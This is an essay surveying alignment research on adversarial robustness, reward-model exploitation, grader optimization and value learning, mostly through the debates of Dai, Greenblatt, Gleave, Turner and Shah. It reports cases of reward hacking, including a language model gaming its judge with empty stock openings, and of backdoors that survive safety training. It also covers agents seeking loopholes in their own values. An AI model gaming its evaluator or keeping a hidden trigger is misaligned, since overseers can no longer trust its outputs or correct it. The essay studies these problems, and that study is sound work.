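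Christiano's guess looks right about the level that robustness eventually reaches, and Yudkowsky's about how much computation it takes to get there. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that human-level robustness on pictures 32 pixels wide would take about 10<sup>30</sup> arithmetic operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 top graphics processors. That is hundreds of millions of times what their best model used. They conclude that progress has to come from better algorithms, which could lower the figure.

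Larger classifiers do better on visibly altered images. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) tested 36 vision models on images with changes such as overlaid patterns, corruptions and unusual artistic styles. The share of correct answers that the changes overturned fell by 3.2 percentage points for each tenfold increase in training data and by 13.4 points for each tenfold increase in model size. These figures partly measure the same effect, because the larger models tended to have more training data. None of the tests used a gradient search to find the worst small change to an image, so they don't show how well the models would withstand such an attack.

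Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) found in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* that increasing a language model's size does not, by itself, reliably make it harder to fool. They attacked classifiers built from open models with 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters. On film reviews, the attack succeeded almost always against the smallest model and less than 20 percent of the time against the largest. On spam detection, one model was easier to fool than another one-fiftieth its size. Adversarial training worked better on large models, which needed fewer examples. But when attacker and defender both doubled their computing power, the attacker gained at every size tested. The attacker's advantage shrank as models grew, and if that trend continued, a large enough model would take more computing power to attack than to defend.

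*Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, October 2026) reanalyses these data for models of up to 2.6 billion parameters. The computation needed to push attack success below 10 percent grew with the number of parameters $N$ as $N^{0.60}$. A model ten times larger therefore needs about four times as much computation for the defence, while its original training takes ten times as much. The defence took about 0.3 percent of the computation used for original training in the smallest model and 0.03 percent in the largest. This calculation holds the attacker's strength fixed, so it favours the defender more than the comparison by Howe and colleagues does. The smaller models also went through more rounds of training against attacks that strengthened more slowly, which may exaggerate the trend.

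Developers can also let a model reason for longer before it answers. *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) tested this on two OpenAI models, o1-preview and o1-mini. On tasks with a clear right answer, such as arithmetic with misleading text inserted, the attack success rate often fell toward zero as reasoning time increased, without any adversarial training. Results were mixed on requests for harmful help, because attackers could find wordings that made it unclear whether an answer would break the rules. More reasoning helps a model apply a clear rule but helps less when the rule is vague, and human values are mostly vague.

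*Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (Wu, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) reports the same split in open models. With more reasoning, one model ignored about 75 percent of the instructions planted in its input, up from about 35 percent, while refusals of harmful requests hardly changed. The paper also counts failures in the reasoning itself, which matter when attackers can read it. By that measure, more reasoning made models less robust, and one model's score fell from about 90 percent to below 20. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) reports that extra reasoning adds more protection if training has already made the model robust.

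None of these measurements shows whether scale and better training remove the weakness in the most capable current models, and Canale makes no claim about those models. Canale surveys earlier studies of jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to break its rules), in which larger models were sometimes harder to break and sometimes easier. One comparison of models with 7 to 70 billion parameters found no relation between size and vulnerability. For the small models that researchers have measured closely, a given level of protection against a given attack takes relatively fewer resources as models grow, but scale has not yet stopped determined attackers from finding new attacks.

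### Which attacks, and whose labels?

Dai's main objection to Davis's essay would stand even if adversarial training worked perfectly on images. Adversarial training takes as given the set of permitted attacks and the correct labels, and both are hard to supply for a value model. The attacker on a value model is a superintelligence searching for the best-scoring future, so the set would have to include anything a superintelligence could do. Zaremba and colleagues raise the same problem for today's language models, whose developers train against known attacks until somebody discovers a new one.

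Experiments support Dai's view that the list matters. Canale found that none of Howe's classifiers reached the 10 percent target against the stronger attack after training on a weak attack that appends random text. Canale also planted a backdoor, a bad behaviour that a particular trigger sets off, in language models of five sizes. A few hundred examples removed it when the defender knew the trigger, but safety training without that knowledge left it in place at four of the five sizes. Zimmerli and colleagues trained image classifiers on images with patterns laid over them, and the protection carried over to new shapes but not to new colours.

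The other difficulty is that a slightly altered plan, unlike a slightly altered photograph, may not keep its label. Changing one number in a prescription, for example, can kill the patient. One commenter suspected that many categories we care about have no smooth boundary, because a tiny change to a business plan can lead to a completely different outcome. Someone replied that a function from plans to profits still exists, so the fault lies with the tools that fail to learn it. The commenter granted that the lack of a smooth boundary rarely matters for ordinary plans, but thought it does matter when somebody picks the plan adversarially.

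Developers could instead ask people to judge each new situation. Dai expected this to be slow and expensive, because networks need so many examples. It could also be dangerous, because human judgment may have adversarial examples of its own. Part of Dai's evidence is Gaziv's result, which gave Davis hope.

### Do human values have adversarial examples?

Dai had asked alignment researchers this question in an earlier discussion. If the brain consists partly of modules that resemble trained networks, people probably judge sensibly only within a limited region of possible situations, surrounded by situations they judge badly. An AI that defers to them could then accidentally lead them out of that region.

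One researcher thought the analogy was weaker than it looks, because people can reason explicitly and notice that a situation is strange, whereas an image classifier only outputs a label. Dai answered that wrong arguments can be persuasive, and that intuition and reasoning can fail together. Checking one against the other often protects people from manipulation by others, though cults and conspiracy theories show that it doesn't always. Dai doubted that it would protect them against much stronger optimization. The researcher mostly agreed but pointed out that explicit reasoning has worked well in environments very unlike those in which humans evolved, while image classifiers fail on inputs very close to their training data.

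That difference matters for how much we can infer from vision. Bartoldson and colleagues note that some attacked images fool people even when they have time to look again, so human perception does have errors close to ordinary inputs. It is much less clear whether moral judgment has such errors. One LessWrong post argued that it does, using an experiment on monkeys in which neurons that help recognize objects were about as easy to mislead as the units of an adversarially trained network. The author reasoned that because the cortex has a similar structure throughout, a person's concept of "good" should be about as fragile as their concept of "dog", and concluded that robust alignment is so hard that it fails even in humans. A commenter concluded instead that alignment might be fairly easy, because a machine would only have to match a standard that adversarially trained networks already reach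 in vision. Both conclusions assume that results about vision also apply to values, which the experiment did not test.

Another participant in the earlier discussion asked what it could mean for someone's values to be wrong. An image classifier is wrong when it disagrees with people, but a person's values have no outside standard unless there is an objective morality. Dai had no formal answer, only an intuition that values make sense for familiar situations and become close to random for very alien ones, and that nobody should treat the random part as what a person really wants. The participant expected to be indifferent between two alien situations, not to rank them at random. Dai then suggested that values apply to our mental models of the world, which can break down before the values do. Ineffective charities might be an everyday case, since they appeal to our sense of doing good without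 helping much.

Dai's proposed remedy was to work out how philosophical reasoning succeeds and use that understanding to correct people's judgments and extend them to new situations. A reply under Davis's essay called this circular, because anyone who asks what is good already relies on some concept of good. Others preferred to wait. One researcher argued that if safety methods keep pace with AI capabilities, people can leave the problem until they have better tools. Dai worried that the first AI systems to transform the world might arrive before the fix. Image classifiers took about a decade to get as close to human vision as they have, and a solution that comes ten years after those systems may come too late.

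## Does a safe AI need values that withstand adversarial search?

Even if every learned model of human values will always have errors that a strong enough search can find, those errors do harm only if something runs that search and acts on the result. Some researchers think developers can correct a reward model about as fast as a policy finds its errors. Others think a well-designed agent would have no reason to look for errors in its own values.

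### Which methods reward a system for fooling its judge?

FAR AI, a research nonprofit whose staff took part in the attacks on KataGo, made the case for concern in *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023). Most alignment proposals use a trained "helper" model, such as a reward model, to train or check the main system that acts in the world. FAR AI assumed that helpers have exploitable errors, then gave what it describes as subjective ratings of the main system's ability and incentive to exploit them.

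| Method | Ability to exploit the helper | Incentive to exploit it | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on a reward model | Medium | High | High |
| Scalable oversight, such as debate between AI systems | Medium | High | High |
| Iterated amplification of an imitator | High | Low | Medium |
| Imitation of human demonstrations | Medium | Low | Low to medium |
| Auditing tools | Low | Medium | Low to medium |

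Reinforcement learning trains a system to maximize the helper's score, so it reinforces any behaviour that exploits an error in that score. The same problem arises in scalable oversight, in which AI assistants help people judge work too complex for them to judge alone. The assistants may stop the main system from tricking the people, but it could still find inputs that trick both the people and the assistants.

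An imitator is trained to match what people did, which doesn't reward it for fooling a judge, but its performance stops at roughly human level. Iterated amplification tries to get past this limit by letting an imitator ask copies of itself questions. The imitator has an incentive to avoid questions that would confuse the copies, although one bad answer could spread through the whole tree of questions. Auditing tools only inspect the main system, so training doesn't reward that system for fooling them unless developers use the results to decide which training runs to keep. But auditing alone doesn't align a system. The low-risk methods therefore can't fully replace the high-risk ones.

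### Can retraining keep up?

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied that reinforcement learning from human feedback doesn't need a robust reward model, because the product is the policy. When the policy's answers start to exploit an error in the reward model, people see those answers the next time they compare outputs, and their labels correct the reward model. A less robust reward model then just requires more human labels. Greenblatt expected this need to shrink, since larger models seem to learn more from each label and companies have commercial reasons to improve the process.

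This standard is much lower than the one most robustness research uses. The reward model only has to score accurately the answers that the current policy tends to produce, and only until the next batch of labels arrives. A new attacker could still fool it, but the policy changes only a limited amount between batches.

Adam Gleave, who heads FAR AI, agreed that in this setting the problem is how many labels are needed. He thought that at worst the policy would move from one exploit to the next, which would make it useless but probably not dangerous. But the number of labels could be enormous. It might grow exponentially if people had to correct most errors one by one, but only linearly if the reward model generalized correctly from each correction.

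Suppose that twenty superficial traits, such as flattery or length, each mislead a reward model, and that a policy can combine them freely. If each correction teaches the reward model to ignore one trait everywhere, twenty corrections are enough, but if each correction fixes only the exact combination that people saw, they would have to work through about a million combinations.

KataGo's training resembled the bad case, since it saw many ring positions and still missed the general idea. But the researchers attacked it by training a new opponent against a fixed defender, which is the higher standard. The experiments on reward model overoptimization support Greenblatt's view, because true quality declined gradually and developers would have had time to collect new labels. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* also strengthens the case for retraining, because its automated search for errors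 means developers don't have to wait for the main policy to find them.

Greenblatt's argument assumes, as Greenblatt stated at the outset, that the policy can't fool the people who supply the labels. Gleave raised the cases where those people can't judge the output at all. Gleave suggested that a reward model might learn to output "I don't know" both in those cases and on adversarial examples, and leave them to scalable oversight. That would be easier than full robustness, but the model would have to detect adversarial examples, a problem Gleave considered far from solved.

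They also disagreed about how much training superhuman systems will need. Gleave expected human feedback to work well when it only has to bring out abilities a model already has. He thought teaching a new ability safely would take far more training, and people couldn't label fast enough to stay ahead of the exploits. Greenblatt answered that a model may already have to be smarter than the people who wrote its training text to predict them well. In that case, bringing out existing abilities could be enough to exceed human level.

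Even if retraining fails, the result may not be a catastrophe. Greenblatt expected that a policy that exploits its reward model would just be a worse product, and that developers would notice early. Gleave worried mainly that once training had rewarded something harmful, part of the network might work against the developers' interests. Later corrections might remove that part or train it to be harder to detect. Greenblatt saw no strong reason to think a temporary incentive to find exploits would change the policy's behavior much elsewhere.

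Gleave proposed a precaution in which developers would train the policy for a while, collect human labels on its answers and update the reward model. They would then return the policy to its earlier state and repeat the training with the improved reward model, so that no version they keep has learned from the errors they found. Counting the extra labels would also show how much more human labelling is needed because of poor robustness.

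Greenblatt also pointed out that developers can leave out the reward model. Direct preference optimization, a method from 2023, trains the policy directly on human comparisons of paired answers. Gleave suspected that this only hides the problem, because the method starts from the same mathematical objective as reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. A policy trained this way can still learn the wrong lesson from the comparisons, even without a separate score to attack.

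### Caring about good behaviour or about the grade

Developers can train a system with a reward model and then leave the reward model out of the finished system. But an agent that scores its own plans continues to search for high scores after release. In 2022 Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, and Garrett Baker argued that developers should not build agents that aim for a high score from a grader, Turner's word for whatever evaluates an agent's proposed plans.

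They asked readers to imagine a mother who wants her son to take school seriously and can choose what he will care about. "Value-child" cares about working hard and behaving well. "Evaluation-child" cares about doing whatever his mother would evaluate as working hard and behaving well, and he uses a mental model of her to predict her verdicts.

At first both boys study. But the mother has a crush on the gym teacher, and evaluation-child's model of her scores plans slightly higher if they keep him near the teacher, so he spends less time working. As he becomes far more intelligent, he discovers that if he writes certain strange symbols on a blackboard with his head tilted at 63 degrees, the model returns a score of ten million instead of the usual eight or nine. Value-child might become just as intelligent, but he has no reason to write the symbols, because writing them isn't hard work.

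On this view, evaluation-child's problem has little to do with how complicated human values are. A grader for planting flowers would fail in the same way if a superintelligent agent searched every possible plan for the one the grader scores highest. Turner was about 95 percent confident that nobody will train a grader that is secure against an equally intelligent agent.

The argument is about what the finished agent wants, so it doesn't rule out using a grader in training or comparing plans. Someone who thinks of five things to do with a brother and picks the one that sounds most fun is using a grader, but wants a good day rather than a high rating. When a commenter asked whether a wide enough search would erase this difference, Turner suggested considering whether the agent would want to be handed the plan it would rate highest of all possible plans. An agent that cares only about the rating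 would want that plan, while ordinary planners wouldn't much want it, except perhaps out of curiosity.

### Do values have to be right everywhere?

Turner concluded that values don't need to be robust in every situation. To Turner, a value is a set of learned influences on decisions, each active in certain circumstances. A person who likes candy may reach for it on sight, plan a trip to buy some when hungry, and salivate on hearing the word. If they stopped salivating at the word, they would still like candy. The person has no single internal quantity called "liking candy" that they try to maximize.

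An agent that can think about its own thinking should also avoid inputs that would fool it. If it wants diamonds, it can predict that studying ways to deceive its diamond-recognizer will not produce any, so it will spend the time on better ways to make them. It still suffers from the optimizer's curse to some degree, but it tries to reduce the effect.

One reader objected that value-child could still make a fatal mistake. He might read some popular neuroscience, decide that surgery would make him more hardworking, ask a friend to operate, and die from the surgery. Turner accepted this. Value-child can overrate a plan, and someone else can deceive him, but he doesn't go looking for plans that he overrates.

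Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher at DeepMind, thought this compared a bad version of one design with a good version of the other. There would be no problem if a mother could give her son exactly the values she intended, but an agent that sincerely pursues the wrong values can still produce bad results. The mother might raise an "almost-value-child" who values challenging work, so he enrols in harder and harder courses and gets worse and worse grades. Likewise, a developer who wants an AI to make diamonds might mistakenly reward it for producing a picture of diamonds. Or the developer might reward it for thinking about "pretty, transparent rocks", and the AI might then fill the universe with clear quartz.

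Turner answered that values tolerate many imperfections. Shah agreed about small ones and thought a careful agent with Shah's own current values would do about as well as one with the values Shah would reach after ideal reflection. Shah worried instead about an agent that has learned to want something else. Turner's candy example shows that a person can lose one habit and still want candy, whereas the quartz-maker has all its habits but wants the wrong thing.

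Shah also defended graders, arguing that a grader doesn't have to be correct about every conceivable plan, only good enough that its particular agent can't exploit the remaining errors. The grader could examine the reasoning behind a plan as well as the plan itself, and it could reject any plan that makes the agent much smarter without also improving the grader. Shah didn't think an agent would be safe just because it considers only two or three plans, since something must have selected those few from all the possible ones.

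Another participant suggested that a grader adds a gap between the values that training instils and the grader's evaluations, on top of the existing gap between what people want and those values. Shah replied that the sizes of the gaps matter more than their number, and that the tools for closing one would mostly close the other. To instil the right values, developers have to notice when they are rewarding a picture of a diamond rather than a real one, and a good grader has to make the same distinction.

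Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of brain-like AI, thought Turner's criticism was really about simple, unchanging graders that face a vast space of plans. A grader that compared each plan with a billion stored patterns could lose a few of them and work just as well, much like Turner's candy-lover. Byrnes also argued that building an agent with its own values only hides the conflict. If the agent's idea of a diamond differs from the programmer's, the programmer sees an exploit where the agent sees a clever way to make diamonds. After they talked, Turner attributed the disagreement to unclear writing and narrowed the definition so that the criticism applies when the grader's output is the main or only thing the agent optimizes.

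With that definition, Turner and Baker have a good argument against one design, but it doesn't show that the alternative is easier to build. An agent that cares about the right thing has no motive to deceive itself about it. But developers must first get it to care about the right thing, and their evidence that it does comes from the same fallible judgments they would use to train a grader.

### Diamonds and liemonds

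The LessWrong user DragonGod asked why safety properties should have to withstand adversarial pressure. DragonGod argued that if a system is trying to break its own safety properties, its designers have already made a serious mistake. DragonGod accepted that chatbots need protection from hostile users, but couldn't see where an adversary inside an AI system would come from.

One commenter answered that the adversary is the agent's own planner. Many designs combine a value network, which scores situations, with a model of the world and a search through possible actions. Because the search looks for high scores, it will tend to lead to any situations that the value network greatly overrates. A defender of Turner's view replied that a planner is a tool, and that the agent decides what to use it for. People plan how to get to the bar or win a promotion, but hardly ever how to maximize their own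 sense of satisfaction.

They tested their positions on an imaginary stone, the "liemond". An agent has learned to value diamonds, but its value function scores liemonds the same as diamonds, and liemonds are so much easier to make that the agent could get a far higher total score by making them. Would it end up doing so?

The defender thought a safe AI doesn't need such values. Training rewarded the agent for getting diamonds, so it asks how people make diamonds, or goes to a jeweller. Both get it diamonds, and each success strengthens the habits that produced it. The agent would accept a liemond if somebody offered one, but nothing in its experience would prompt it to invent one.

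The critic thought that this underrated intelligence. People who value saving lives have come up with the idea of freezing people's heads so that computers can later run copies of their minds. Nothing in their past rewarded such a plan, and it passes on no genes, so by the standard of evolution it is a bizarre loophole. Habits that keep an agent away from most liemond plans may not help much either, because a good optimizer will still find one even if only five remain out of a thousand.

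The critic also doubted that training would remove the habit of looking for loopholes. Suppose the agent finds an error in its value function every 100 training steps and people need 50 steps to correct it. During those 50 steps, the agent is rewarded for the habit that found the error. The correction then changes the value function but may never penalize the habit. The defender replied that habits that lead to real diamonds are rewarded throughout and should gradually replace the habit of looking for loopholes.

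Both accepted that an agent which simply runs a tree search and takes the action with the highest expected value is optimizing its value function. They disagreed about whether capable agents will work like that. The critic offered another design, which chooses among possible histories of the world $h$ with probability

$$P(h) = \frac{e^{U(h)/T}}{\sum_{h'} e^{U(h')/T}}$$

where $U(h)$ is the agent's score for a history and $T$ is a temperature. The lower the temperature, the more the choice concentrates on the highest scores. The defender objected that no agent could score every possible history, and that it would be unwise to try. A real agent would draw its candidates from a generator shaped by past success.

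Invented numbers can illustrate how much protection such a generator gives. Suppose one history in a thousand contains diamonds and scores 10, and one in a billion contains liemonds and scores 100. At a temperature of 10, the agent picks diamonds over liemonds by about 120 to 1. At a temperature of 5, it picks liemonds by 66 to 1. Suppose a better generator then makes liemond plans a million times rarer. At a temperature of 5, the agent now picks diamonds by about 15,000 to 1, but at 2.5 it picks liemonds by more than 4,000 to 1. A good generator makes the agent much safer at a given strength of search, but a stronger search (a lower temperature) can cancel that benefit. The dispute about computer-generated faces raises the same issue, with the generator here keeping the agent to familiar plans.

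KataGo, a working agent with a value network and a tree search, gives the defender some support. More search makes it play better, so searching for highly rated positions doesn't generally lead it into ones that it overrates. Its worst errors came to light only when an opponent was trained to find them. However, Go is a favourable case. KataGo knows the rules exactly, and its search includes an opponent's replies, which can reveal that a tempting move is bad. An agent in the wider world has to predict consequences with a learned model, and often has no opponent to expose the flaws in a plan.

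By the end, the critic agreed that an agent wanting a million dollars would not hack its own mind to believe it had the money, since it can predict that it would still be poor. But if training had left it unable to see why real money is better than counterfeit, it would print counterfeit money and be satisfied. It would have learned a value its makers didn't intend, without fooling itself. This is Shah's objection again, and Turner's distinction between the two children doesn't answer it.

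Whether an agent searches for such errors or just comes across them also matters less once circumstances change. An error that was harmless in training because the agent couldn't make liemonds becomes exploitable once it can. The defender's agent is safer here because it isn't looking for liemonds, but it will take them if they turn up in the ordinary course of making diamonds.

### Language models that act

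The critic made an exception for language models because a model that only predicts text has no planner, so its users are the ones looking for inputs that break it. This exception no longer covers the leading systems. Developers now train language models by reinforcement learning, often on tasks such as programming where software can check the result, and the models work as agents that make, test and revise plans.

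This involves two kinds of search. During training, reinforcement learning will exploit errors in the score whether or not the model represents the score. During use, the model may also search deliberately, by reasoning about which actions will satisfy a test or a reviewer. FAR AI's table is about the incentives that training creates, while Turner and Baker's argument is about the motives of the resulting agent, so a high-risk method could in principle still produce a value-child.

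Reward hacking in training doesn't by itself show whether a model is pursuing the score or has just picked up a habit that the score rewarded. For example, one language model learned to give its judge stock openings with no solution after them, because a flaw in the scoring rewarded them. One way to find out which kind of model it was would be to repair the judge and stop training. A model with only a habit would go on writing the same openings, while one that wanted a high score, and knew about the repair, would try something else.

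Researchers ran a similar test on the game-playing system that had learned to run to the right-hand edge of each level. When they moved the coin, the system often ran past it to the edge, although only the coin earned a reward. This result fits both Turner's view that trained agents need not care about their scores, since the system wasn't pursuing the reward, and Shah's view, since it had learned the wrong goal. But the system was small and, unlike a language model, couldn't reason about its own training.

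That ability could itself change what a model pursues. One writer on the Alignment Forum worries that a future language model agent will begin to reason about its own goals, and that this will take it so far from its training situations that its goals generalize badly. The writer also sees reasons for hope, since the model may be decent enough to choose good goals however long it reflects, or may see no reason to question the ones it has. Turner's case for reflective agents depends on a similar hope. Reflection helps an agent protect the values it has, so the outcome depends on whether training gave it good ones before it began to reflect.
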